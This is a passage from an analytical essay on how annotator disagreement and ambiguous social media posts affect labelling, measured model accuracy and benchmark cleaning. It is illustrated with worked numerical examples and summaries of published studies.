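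Missing rules can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because models also disagreed more on contested texts when Nakamura and colleagues used the detailed original codebooks. But those texts were also political, and annotators' values may matter less when they decide whether a sentence is nostalgic than when they decide whether it is sexist.

### The limit set by three votes

Both studies used three people's votes to decide which texts were contested, and this limits how well any model can score. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 200 of which divide readers evenly, three readers would disagree on 37% of the posts, close to the 34% in the Arabic corpus.

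A perfect detector would flag all 200 evenly divided posts and nothing else. Those include 150 of the 366 contested posts (41%) and 50 of the 634 unanimous ones (8%), which gives an AUROC of only 0.67. The best model on the Arabic comments scored 0.672, which would be about as good as possible in a corpus like the invented one.

We don't know how Arabic readers in general would split on the real comments, so this doesn't show that the models did well. The limit would be higher if readers either agreed completely or split evenly on most comments. It may also be higher for a model trained on the same annotators' labels, since it can learn their individual habits. But a low AUROC against three votes isn't enough on its own to show that a model fails to recognise ambiguity.

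### Errors that models share

If models make the same mistakes, they will agree even on ambiguous posts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

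When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four of its models missed six of 46 difficult science questions. GPT and Claude models were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer, but there were only 12 such cases, so the overlap could have been chance.

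These questions had right answers. When a task has only two labels, two models that are both wrong about a post always choose the same label, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same posts. MARBERT, AraBERT and GPT-5.6 Terra under two different prompts were all wrong on 48 of the 1,347 Arabic test comments. Counting GPT-5.6 Terra once and assuming each model was wrong on a little over a fifth of the comments, we would expect all three to be wrong on about 15 if their errors were independent.

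A single researcher sorted these 48 comments by type. Eleven were attacks on a specific woman and another 11 were derogatory generalisations about women, yet the majority had labelled all 22 as not sexist. The generalisations may be labelling mistakes. Six comments depended on the video or the thread, and may have been impossible for any model to label from the text alone.

### Combining the votes of models and annotators

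Models can make the same mistake, so their votes are most useful alongside the annotators' votes. The table applies when the gold label is the annotators' majority label and the models come from different companies and can apply the codebook reasonably well.

| Models | Annotators | Models and gold label | Likely explanations | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Unanimous | Same | Clear post, or a mistake that everyone shares | Check a small random sample |
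| Agree | Unanimous | Different | Models share an error or use a different definition, or annotators knew something that the text doesn't show; sometimes a mislabelled post | Reread with the codebook and any missing context |
| Agree | Split | Same | One annotator slipped, or the post divides people and the models share one reading | Ask the outvoted annotator to explain, and collect more votes |
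| Agree | Split | Different | Mislabelled post, or an ambiguous one on which the models favour the minority reading | Ask annotators on both sides to explain |
| Split | Split | Some match | Ambiguous post or missing rule | Look for a gap in the codebook, and otherwise keep the vote distribution |
| Split | Unanimous | Some match | Models differ in ability or values, or the post is ambiguous and a few annotators happened to agree | See which models dissent, and collect more votes |

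Posts on which the models agree but the annotators split are the easiest to misinterpret. The models may have learned the same reading of a joke or the same view of what counts as sexist, in which case their agreement doesn't show whether the other reading is defensible. Someone searching for mislabelled posts may still take that agreement as proof that the annotators made a mistake. We can't detect these posts by adding more models of the same kind.

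When a corpus has only one gold label per post, we can't see how the annotators voted. If models agree with each other but not with the gold label, that label may be a plain mistake, the result of a 2–1 vote, or a unanimous judgment that the models don't share. This is why Nahum and colleagues needed experts to review the test examples where models contradicted the labels.

### An experiment that could settle it

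Bazaid and Zubiaga could run a first test without collecting new data, because they already have answers from MARBERT, AraBERT, GPT-5.6 Terra and four Arabic language models on the same test comments. They could compute the Gini impurity of these answers for each comment and check whether it finds contested comments better than any single model does. They would need to run the test both with and without the four Arabic models, which often labelled harmless comments sexist and might only add noise.

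A decisive test would need more votes on each post. Researchers could choose 1,000 social media posts without using a model and have 20 people from the relevant community label each one. Some weeks later, the same people would label part of the sample again and explain their answers. This would show which posts really divide readers, which divisions last, and which votes people would take back.

For the models, the fair comparison is between ten models from different companies, each run once, and a single model run ten times, so that both approaches use ten answers per post. Each of the ten models should take a turn as the single model. Every run should use the same codebook as the annotators, and the whole experiment should be done twice, once with a brief codebook and once with a detailed one.

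If the panel's advantage comes from variety among models, the panel should beat repeated runs under both codebooks. If models disagree mainly because the codebook lacks rules, that advantage should shrink under the detailed codebook. If the panel finds posts the codebook has no rule for but misses posts on which people keep giving different answers for different reasons, cross-model disagreement would be good for repairing codebooks but poor for finding clashes of values.

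## How unsettled posts distort measured accuracy

Most test sets still contain ambiguous posts, each with a single gold label. A model's accuracy is the share of all the gold labels in the test set that it reproduces. A match on a clear post shows that the model classified the post correctly, but on an ambiguous post it may only show that the model's output happened to be the same defensible label that the annotators chose.

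### Accuracy as a weighted sum

If a share w of the posts is ambiguous, overall accuracy is (1 − w) × accuracy on clear posts + w × accuracy on ambiguous posts.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 700 are clear and 300 divide readers evenly between two labels. A perfect reader gets all 700 clear posts right. On the other 300, a vote among a few randomly chosen annotators is equally likely to produce either label, so the reader matches the vote on about 150. The reader's expected accuracy is therefore 85%. This is the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy any model can reach on this test set.

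A model that is right on 95% of the clear posts would score about 81.5% (665 clear posts plus 150 ambiguous ones, out of 1,000). That is only 3.5 points below the ceiling of 85%, although it sounds mediocre. Of the model's 185 errors, 35 are misreadings, and the other 150 are on ambiguous posts, where a perfect reader would make just as many. Halving the number of misreadings would be a large improvement, but it would raise the score by less than two points.

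The 85% ceiling assumes that each post's annotators are a random sample of readers. If the same two strict annotators labelled both the training and the test posts, a model could learn their habits and score above 85% without being better at interpreting posts.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range of results, calculated by counting every ambiguous text first as outside a category and then as inside it. A similar calculation for accuracy gives the model above a range of 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on whether all 300 ambiguous posts count as wrong or right. They acknowledge that such ranges may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread. Here, it would be more useful to report 95% accuracy on the clear posts and the number of posts excluded.

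### How luck affects rankings

The perfect reader will match 150 of the ambiguous posts on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 posts, or 0.87 percentage points of overall accuracy. If two perfect readers guess independently on these posts, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 12 posts, or 1.2 points.

This is enough to produce a ranking among equally good models. The scores of two such models will differ by at least one point 44% of the time and by at least two points 11% of the time. On a leaderboard of ten, the expected gap between first and last place is about 2.7 points.

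Unsettled posts can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose one model gets all 700 clear posts right and another gets 690. The first should lead by one percentage point overall, but the second will score higher about 20% of the time.

Running the test again doesn't remove the effect of luck, because the gold labels stay the same. A model that gives the same answers each time will keep any lead it got by luck, so the lead will look reproducible, even though new votes on the ambiguous posts could reverse it. A larger test set reduces the effect of luck. With 10,000 posts in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the difference in scores falls to 0.4 points, but the accuracy ceiling stays at 85%.

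Real models rarely guess independently, because they often interpret a post the same way. Only the ambiguous posts on which two models give different answers can separate their scores, and the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the number of such posts. Independent guessers differ on about 150 of the 300. If two models differ on only 60, the standard deviation would be about eight posts, or 0.8 points. Rankings of similar models are therefore more stable, but their scores can all be too high or too low together.

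### Why agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, because it doesn't have to vary in the way that individual people do. Agreement between annotators is therefore not a limit on a model's accuracy, though researchers often treat it as one, as Mozetič and colleagues did for tweet sentiment.

Suppose that on every post, 80% of people favour one label and 20% favour another. Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both choose the popular label (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both choose the other one (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always gives the popular label agrees with a single annotator 80% of the time, with the majority of three annotators 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and with the majority of five 94.2% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can reach therefore depends on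 how many votes produced each gold label, even though agreement between two annotators stays at 68%.

Agreement can also equal the ceiling. In another corpus, where 36% of the posts are perfectly clear and 64% divide readers evenly, two annotators would again agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the best possible model would also score 68%, and more votes per post wouldn't raise this. The two corpora have the same level of agreement, yet their ceilings for three-vote gold labels are 89.6% and 68%. The agreement rate therefore gives only a minimum for the best possible model's score.

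Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with simulated annotators. Each item had a number x, drawn from a bell curve around zero, and each annotator gave it the positive label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items and all 100 test items. A logistic regression model trained on their labels had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 between the two annotators.

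In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how far apart their thresholds for the positive label were, and how much information the model lacked. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 26 of 27 combinations. In the exception, the annotators were consistent and shared a threshold, but the model lacked an important variable. The model's advantage was larger when the annotators' thresholds differed, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

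These are simple simulations, but real systems have beaten annotators' agreement too. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 such systems across six papers. They suggest that the belief that models can't exceed this agreement survived partly because older models were too weak to reach the annotators' level, and partly because agreement does predict how well models will do. In their first experiment, agreement and model performance had a correlation of 0.48.

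A team that makes this mistake may conclude that a dataset is no longer useful once its model reaches the level of agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity whose creators collected new ratings partly because models had reached that level on older tests.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

If we knew what share of all readers would choose each label for a post, we could calculate the accuracy ceiling directly. We have only a few votes per post, and these make posts look clearer than they are. When readers are split 50/50 between two labels, one label still gets at least two of three votes, and the larger share averages 75%. Treating vote shares as the true shares would therefore put the ceiling against a single annotator at 75% instead of 50%.

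Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the lowest possible error rate on GoEmotions, where most comments have only three votes. With the emotions grouped into seven classes and predictions scored against a randomly chosen annotator, the estimate was 25.8% when calculated directly from the votes and 39.1% when corrected for the small number of votes. A widely available RoBERTa classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which is well above the first estimate but about equal to the second.

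Annotators' mistakes also add uncertainty, because they create disagreement on posts that aren't ambiguous. Subtracting an estimate of these mistakes lowered the first figure from 25.8% to 19.7%. The estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is too high. The only claim that held under every method and setting was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

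Three other fine-tuned classifiers, including a larger one, had error rates between 38.2% and 41.9%. These similar rates might mean that all three had reached the ceiling, or that they share weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini had an error rate of 52.6%, so the unavoidable share of its error was smaller. The 33% therefore applies only to one classifier on one dataset.

Inoshita found a similar range for offensive language and irony, with cautious estimates that 41% and 36% of the error, respectively, was unavoidable. These classifiers had not been fine-tuned on the corpora, so unavoidable error would presumably make up a larger share of a better classifier's errors.

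### Scores on unanimous and contested posts

A simpler approach is to report accuracy separately for posts on which annotators agreed and posts on which they didn't. On HateXplain, the BERT model that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels was right on 80.1% of the 974 unanimous test posts and 57.9% of the 950 contested ones. The weighted sum is 69.1%, the overall accuracy they report. (They give the size of the test set as 1,892 posts, but their counts by label add up to 1,924, and only that total reproduces the overall score.)

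The same model would get a different overall score on a different mix of posts. If only a quarter of the test posts were contested, it would score about 75%. A new dataset could therefore raise the model's score by about five points just because its makers had deleted most of the contested posts.

Among contested posts, the model was right on 74.3% of those with the gold label "hateful" but only 45.4% of those labelled "offensive". Offensive posts were also contested most often (67.9%, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones). Muhumuza and colleagues then trained one model on the vote distributions and another with a separate output for each annotator. The first had almost the same accuracy gap between unanimous and contested posts as the original model. The second did slightly better on unanimous posts (82.6%) and worse on contested ones (54.5%), which widened the gap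 from 22 to 28 points.

*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small language models on 1,354 posts about the 2024 Mexican elections. Three native speakers had labelled the sentiment of each post, agreeing unanimously on 849 and disagreeing on 505. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) trained T5-11B, a text-generating model, to sort Reddit posts about opioids into six categories such as "misuse", "addiction" and "recovery", and tested it on 150 posts that three crowd workers had labelled. The table shows the results when the input included no worked examples or explanations.

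| Posts | Model | Measure | Unanimous | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | BERT | Accuracy | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Opioid posts | T5-11B | Accuracy | 95.5% | 68.0% |
| Spanish political posts | GPT-4.1-mini | F1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Spanish political posts | DeepSeek-R1 8B | F1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Spanish political posts | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

All five models did much worse on contested posts, as did the models tested on the Arabic comments. The sizes of the drops aren't comparable, though, because the tasks have different numbers of labels and F1 is a different measure from accuracy. The formula above also doesn't apply to F1, because the F1 score for a whole test set is not the weighted average of the scores for its parts.

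All 1,354 Spanish posts have a gold label, even though the three annotators chose three different labels for some of the 505 contested posts. Any gold label for a post with such a three-way split has the support of only one annotator. This alone would lower every model's score.

Annotators also disagreed more often about YouTube posts (153 of 295, or 52%) than about Facebook posts (104 of 338, or 31%). The YouTube posts therefore had less reliable gold labels, which could lower a model's score on them even if it handled YouTube's language well.

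Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, split their data by question instead of by post. Annotators answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, most of them videos about a German state election. The annotators agreed well on whether a post was political (Krippendorff's alpha 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but less well on whether it was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about entertainment. Ruiz and colleagues scored models with F1 on the first two questions and soft metrics on the other three, so their results don't show how much accuracy falls when annotators disagree.

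Models can score poorly on a question that people agree on, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the posts are ambiguous. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a model that handles images and text, had an F1 score of 0.83 on whether a post was political but only 0.40 on whether it concerned Saxony.

### What a drop on contested posts can show

As with the McGill tweets, part of these drops would appear even if every post were equally ambiguous, because contested posts have less reliable gold labels. The drops alone therefore don't show that models struggle with ambiguity.

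In the corpus where every post divides readers 80/20, a perfect reader who always gives the popular label would match 98.5% of the gold labels from three unanimous votes, but only 80% of those from 2–1 votes. The posts are all equally ambiguous, and accuracy drops by 18.5 points only because the unpopular label wins more often in 2–1 votes than in unanimous ones.

As noted earlier, HateXplain's share of contested posts fits this corpus, but it fits one with 45% of posts at 50/50 and the rest at 90/10 equally well. The table compares a perfect reader's expected accuracy on each with BERT's actual scores, treating HateXplain's three labels as two for simplicity:

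| | Unanimous | Contested | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader, every post 80/20 | 98.5% | 80% | 90% |
| Perfect reader, mix of 50/50 and 90/10 | 89% | 62% | 76% |
| BERT on HateXplain | 80% | 58% | 69% |

We can't tell from three votes per post whether HateXplain is more like the first corpus or the second. BERT is 22 points below the ceiling on contested posts if it is like the first, but only four points below if it is like the second. In the second case, most of BERT's avoidable errors are on posts where the annotators agreed.

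A drop in accuracy on contested posts shows that the overall score combines two different levels of performance, and that the model often departs from the majority when annotators disagree. It doesn't on its own show that the posts are ambiguous, that the model misread them, or that a better model would close the gap. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the labels because all three of their training methods failed to close the gap. But all three used BERT and were scored against the same majority labels, so either the model or the labels could explain the failure.

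There is better evidence that the annotators weren't simply careless. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of annotators on posts where the votes split between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, so people who disagreed about the label had mostly noticed the same words. This fits the idea that they had different thresholds for hate, although a careless reader would probably highlight the slur in a post too.

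In the opioid study, Yang and colleagues rescored the contested posts and accepted any label that at least one annotator had chosen. T5-11B's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 84.0%, so in half of its errors it had given the outvoted annotator's label. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the five other categories, only a fifth would have matched. An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because some pairs of categories, such as misuse and addiction, are easy to confuse. The rise also amounts to only about eight posts, but Yang and colleagues found a similar one, from 60.3% to 84.6%, on posts labelled by experts.

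In the other half of the errors, the model gave a label that no annotator had chosen. This happened on 16% of the contested posts, compared with 4.5% of the unanimous posts, even though the contested posts had two acceptable labels instead of one. Contested posts therefore seem both to be harder for the model to classify and to have less reliable gold labels.

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues had each model rewrite positive posts as negative ones and vice versa, then label the new versions. GPT-4.1-mini's F1 score on contested posts rose from 0.44 to 0.55 after rewriting, but the smaller models didn't improve. They suggest that the rewritten posts may have expressed sentiment more explicitly, which would mean that the original wording was part of the reason for the low score. However, GPT-4.1-mini was labelling its own text, and the team rewrote no neutral posts, so the two scores cover different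 sets of posts.

A cleaner test would use one group of annotators to determine which posts count as contested and a separate group to provide the gold labels. If every post divided readers 80/20, a perfect reader would then score 89.6% on both contested and uncontested posts, and the misleading drop would disappear. Any remaining drop would reflect a real difference between the posts. Inoshita divides annotators in a similar way, estimating the ceiling from one half and scoring the classifier against the other.

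### Counting any annotator's label as correct

Yang and colleagues' generous scoring counts an answer as an error only if no annotator gave it, which seems like a natural way to separate a model's errors from ambiguity. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) applied it to four sets of dialogue, two of them from the television series *Friends* and none from social media.

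In one study, researchers tested language models against the original labels and found that errors clustered on lines with negations, exclamations and interjections. Because several models failed on the same kinds of line, the researchers suspected the labels. Shared errors are weak evidence of bad labels, since models often make the same mistakes even on questions with right answers. The researchers then had four people relabel 200 lines from each dataset and counted the original label as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes agreed on only 35% of the lines, and most of those were neutral. Average kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43.

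The accuracy of eight models ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 when any of the five labels counted as correct. Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many apparent errors reflect ambiguity in the annotations. The low agreement supports this, but the high accuracy scores are weaker evidence because the scoring rule also counts annotators' mistakes as correct answers.

Under the rule, a model that always gave the answer most people reject would score 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) on the 80/20 corpus, because that is how often at least one of five annotators would choose that answer. Adding annotators would raise the score further. When a task has only two labels, the rule is useless on contested posts because both labels count as correct.

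### Removing annotators' slips from the score

A fairer comparison would count only the opinions that annotators really hold. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to identify these opinions in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they estimated how consistently each annotator labelled the same kind of language, and treated the most consistent responses as that person's "primary" labels. They then compared a model's predictions with these individual labels instead of with a majority vote.

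Suppose 80 of 100 annotators call a comment harmless and 20 call it toxic, but ten of those 20 would change their minds if they saw it again. A model that answers "harmless" scores 100% against the majority vote, 80% against the raw votes and 90% against the annotators' stable opinions. The score against stable opinions is below 100% because ten annotators would still call the comment toxic, and above 80% because the other ten toxic votes were slips and no longer count against the model.

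On a comment toxicity task, this correction lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. Gordon and colleagues conclude that standard scores greatly overstate how well models do on such tasks. This is true if we want to know how often individual people would accept a model's decisions, which matters for a moderation system because it affects everyone who reads a site.

But the fall from 0.95 to 0.73 does not measure model error. If two people hold opposite stable opinions about the same comment, a model that gives the comment one score can't match both, so even the best possible model of this kind would score below 1. To find how much of the remaining shortfall comes from model error, we would need to calculate that best score from the same opinions and compare it with 0.73.

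### Dividing errors between the task and the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to estimate how much of a model's labelling error comes from the task and how much from the model. They used four education tasks with ordered labels, such as rating the grammar of learners' sentences. Two graduate students labelled a small sample that already had gold labels, using the same instructions as the models. If people make errors at rate H and the model at rate M, the method attributes M × H / (H + M) to the task and the rest to the model. It does this separately for errors of one step on the scale and errors of two or more.

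For example, if people are wrong on 20% of items and the model on 30%, then 12 points of the model's error come from the task and 18 from the model. Separating small errors from large ones is also useful for sentiment scales, because confusing "weakly positive" with "strongly positive" matters less than confusing positive with negative.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and that almost all of the improvement was in the model's share of the errors. The task's share changed by less than one point on each task. They take this as support for their method, but their formula makes such a result likely whatever caused the improvement. For example, if people are wrong 20% of the time and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 35%, the task's share falls by 0.6 points and the model's by 4.4.

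The human error rates are also uncertain. The main analysis used 20 items per task, so even if the two students' 40 answers were independent, an error rate of 20% would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

More seriously, the formula uses only the two error rates and does not account for which posts people and the model got wrong. Suppose that people make 200 errors on 1,000 posts and a model makes 300. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 60 posts. If the same difficult posts caused most of the errors, both could be wrong on as many as 200. The formula attributes 120 of the model's errors to the task in either case. Counting the posts that both got wrong would be a better guide, but someone would have to reread those posts, because a wrong gold label would make a careful annotator and a good model both appear wrong.

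## What happens when ambiguous posts are removed or relabelled

A team cleaning a corpus has four main options for a flagged post: delete it, replace its gold label with the models' answer, ask an expert to decide, or keep it together with its annotators' votes.

The choice to remove or relabel ambiguous posts matters a great deal for tweets such as "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter", which three crowd workers called offensive and two did not. The tweet comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), in which five workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The paper's published examples are slightly altered so that nobody can trace the tweets.

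If a team deletes the tweet, the corpus has one fewer example of friendly swearing. If the models label it "not offensive" and the team adopts that label, it contradicts three of the five workers. An expert's answer would depend on the codebook. The guidelines of OffensEval, a shared task on offensive tweets, count profanity as offensive, so an expert who followed them would keep the label. An expert who asked whether the tweet insults anybody would change it. If the team keeps the votes, later users can see the 3–2 split, but they can't score a model's accuracy on the tweet without choosing one of the two labels.

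Removing or relabelling ambiguous posts in the test set changes what a score means. If a team makes these changes only in the training set, they affect the model instead, and the team can check whether they helped by scoring the model on the unchanged test set.

### Deleting posts from a test set

Suppose a test set has 500 posts about sport and 500 about politics, and readers split evenly on how to label 50 of the sport posts and 250 of the political ones. A model labels 441 of the 450 clear sport posts and 225 of the 250 clear political posts correctly. It matches the gold label on half of the ambiguous posts.

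| Topic | Posts | Ambiguous posts | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 500 | 50 | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Politics | 500 | 250 | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 81.6% | 95.1% |

Deleting the ambiguous posts raises the score by 13.5 points without any change to the model. It also reduces the share of political posts in the test set from half to 36%. A moderation team that relied on the new scores would expect one in ten decisions on political posts to conflict with the annotators' majority label, but on real posts the rate would be three in ten.

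In practice, the team doesn't know which posts are ambiguous. If it deletes every post on which three annotators split, it will lose many fairly clear posts and keep some evenly divided ones, as the earlier example of 1,000 posts showed.

Deletion also changes the mix of labels. Based on the HateXplain counts that Muhumuza and colleagues published, deleting the 950 contested test posts would raise BERT's accuracy by 11 points. But it would also reduce the share of offensive posts, the most contested class, from 28% to 18%, and increase the share of normal posts from 41% to 52%. A program that called every post normal would therefore gain 11 points too, and BERT's lead over it would stay at about 28 points.

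The effect is larger when one label is rare. Leonardelli and colleagues collected about 400,000 tweets by hashtag and keyword and estimated how annotators would have voted on them. The estimates are rough because they were projected from the agreement among five classifiers. About 11.4% of the tweets would be offensive by majority vote. Deleting the tweets with 3–2 votes would remove 39% of the offensive tweets but only 9% of the others, lowering the offensive share to 8.0%. Keeping only unanimous tweets would lower it to 4.9%.

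Removing ambiguous posts would also make some kinds of language rarer in the dataset. Among the tweets that split annotators 3–2, Leonardelli and colleagues found many rhetorical questions, pronouns that referred to earlier tweets, and outbursts of anger with no clear target. A test set without these tweets can't show how well a model handles them.

The 2020 OffensEval English task gives an idea of how much easier a test becomes when ambiguous posts are removed. Most systems entered in the task had F1 scores above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new votes on each of 1,173 test tweets and rescored 81 of the 85 entries on them. The average F1 was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on those with 4–1 votes and 0.656 on those with 3–2 votes.

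They attribute the high scores in the shared task partly to its small number of hard tweets, and they want test sets to include more. But tweets with 3–2 votes made up 9.6% of the OffensEval sample and an estimated 12.4% of the 400,000 tweets, so the shared task was only slightly easier than ordinary Twitter in this respect. A test set with many more contested tweets would be harder than the tweets a deployed system classifies. This is fine if the team reports accuracy separately for each level of agreement, because users can then weight the figures to match their own posts.

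### The case for discarding

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make the best case for deletion. They want test labels to be reliably correct, and they say labels can fall short because an annotator was careless, the guidelines were unclear, or annotators reasonably interpreted the text differently. One example of reasonable disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say it doesn't, but some regulators have argued that it does.

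Bowman and Dahl worry that a model can outscore individual annotators on ambiguous items simply by learning the usual answer. Models had the same kind of advantage in Richie and colleagues' simulations. Bowman and Dahl say the simplest solution is to discard ambiguous items along with mislabelled ones.

A test whose questions each have one right answer needn't be limited to easy language. One proposal is to use multiple-choice questions in which one answer is debatable and all the others are clearly wrong, so that any sound model should choose the debatable one. A similar approach could work for social media posts. If annotators can't agree whether a post is positive or neutral but all agree that it isn't negative, the test can ask only whether it is negative. The post then stays in the test, and the question has one right answer.

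Researchers have also removed ambiguous items from other kinds of benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks of maths, logic, reading and similar skills. They removed 662 as ambiguous or badly written, more than half of them from a single set of questions about photographs. For most of the benchmarks, faulty labels or questions caused more than half of the apparent model failures.

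With the bad questions removed, the remaining errors were easier to interpret. When asked which of two events happened second, several then-leading models named the first one over 85% of the time. Developers had missed this weakness because they assumed that the last few errors on an old benchmark were due to bad questions. A sentiment test that contained only clear posts would make errors easier to interpret in the same way.

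*JAMMEval* (2026) describes a similar revision of Japanese benchmarks that combine images and text. After faulty and ambiguous questions were removed or replaced, every model's accuracy rose and scores varied less from run to run. The models' ranking hardly changed on most of the datasets.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, kept the questions they couldn't settle when they reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and released the other 689 as a separate "uncertain" set, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. The seven models in their main comparison gained between 8 and 12 points on the revised exam and stayed in the same order. Much of the gain came from correcting wrong answers, so it doesn't show what deleting ambiguous questions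 would do.

Deleting the uncertain questions would have changed the exam's mix of subjects. Among the questions that failed the first check, over 92% of the problem statements in maths and in biology and medicine were valid. In engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed "other" group, only 22–27% were valid, and reviewers left most of the rest uncertain. This difference may reflect the reviewers' expertise as much as the quality of the questions, because Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to five scientific fields in which they could check answers reliably. A team that deletes the questions its reviewers can't settle may therefore delete the subjects they know least about.

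Whether to discard ambiguous posts also depends on the purpose of the test. Bowman and Dahl discuss benchmarks for general language understanding, and suggest vote distributions as an alternative for benchmarks with other goals. Clear posts are enough to test whether a model understands negation, but a platform that wants to know how often its users will dispute a model's decisions needs the ambiguous posts too, because many of the disputes will be about them. Discarding is a particular problem for a label such as HateXplain's "offensive", for which two thirds of the test posts were contested.

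### When models choose which posts to change

Cleaning becomes circular when a team uses models to choose which posts to delete or relabel, then scores similar models on the cleaned data. As we saw, the corrections prompted by Nahum and colleagues' ensemble could only raise its score. The problem is worse for ambiguous posts, because reviewers will often find the models' label reasonable.

In an extreme example, a test set has 700 clear posts and 300 ambiguous ones, and each ambiguous post has two defensible labels. Models A and B each get 665 of the clear posts right. On the ambiguous posts, model A always gives the same answer as the panel of models used for cleaning, while model B's answers are independent of the panel's. The panel contradicts the gold label on 150 of the ambiguous posts. Reviewers leave the clear posts unchanged.

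| What the team does | Posts left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Deletes the 150 ambiguous posts on which the panel contradicts the gold label | 850 | 95.9% | 87.1% |
| Gives those 150 posts the panel's label | 1,000 | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| Deletes all 300 ambiguous posts | 700 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The two models are equally good, but deleting the posts whose gold label disagrees with the panel gives model A a lead of about 9 points, and relabelling them gives it a lead of 15. Deleting all the ambiguous posts favours neither model. The bias comes from removing only those ambiguous posts whose gold label disagrees with the panel.

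Vendrow and colleagues reduced this problem by using several models and having people inspect every question that at least one model got wrong. They acknowledge that they would miss a bad question if all the models matched the benchmark's answer. This is less likely when the models are more varied. If four models each chose independently and at random between two defensible labels, all four would match the gold label on one ambiguous post in 16. If they all shared one reading, they would match it on half.

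*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models do share readings. The researchers combined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement, and had four language models answer each one. People reviewed an example if at least one model contradicted the original label and three automated judges accepted that model's reasoning. The reviewers judged 117 of these 344 examples mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, and attributed the other 68 to model error. The researchers corrected the mislabelled examples and moved the ambiguous ones to a separate set.

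Seo and colleagues then tested nine other models on the ambiguous examples, using the original labels. Seven of the nine had macro-F1 scores between 7.5 and 13.5 out of 100, where guessing would score near 50. To score that low, a model has to give the opposite of the original label almost every time. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks had different conventions for labelling ambiguous cases, but unfamiliar conventions should bring scores down towards the level of guessing, not far below it. A more likely explanation is that the examples were in this set because a model had classified them differently from their labels, and most of the other models classified them as that model did.

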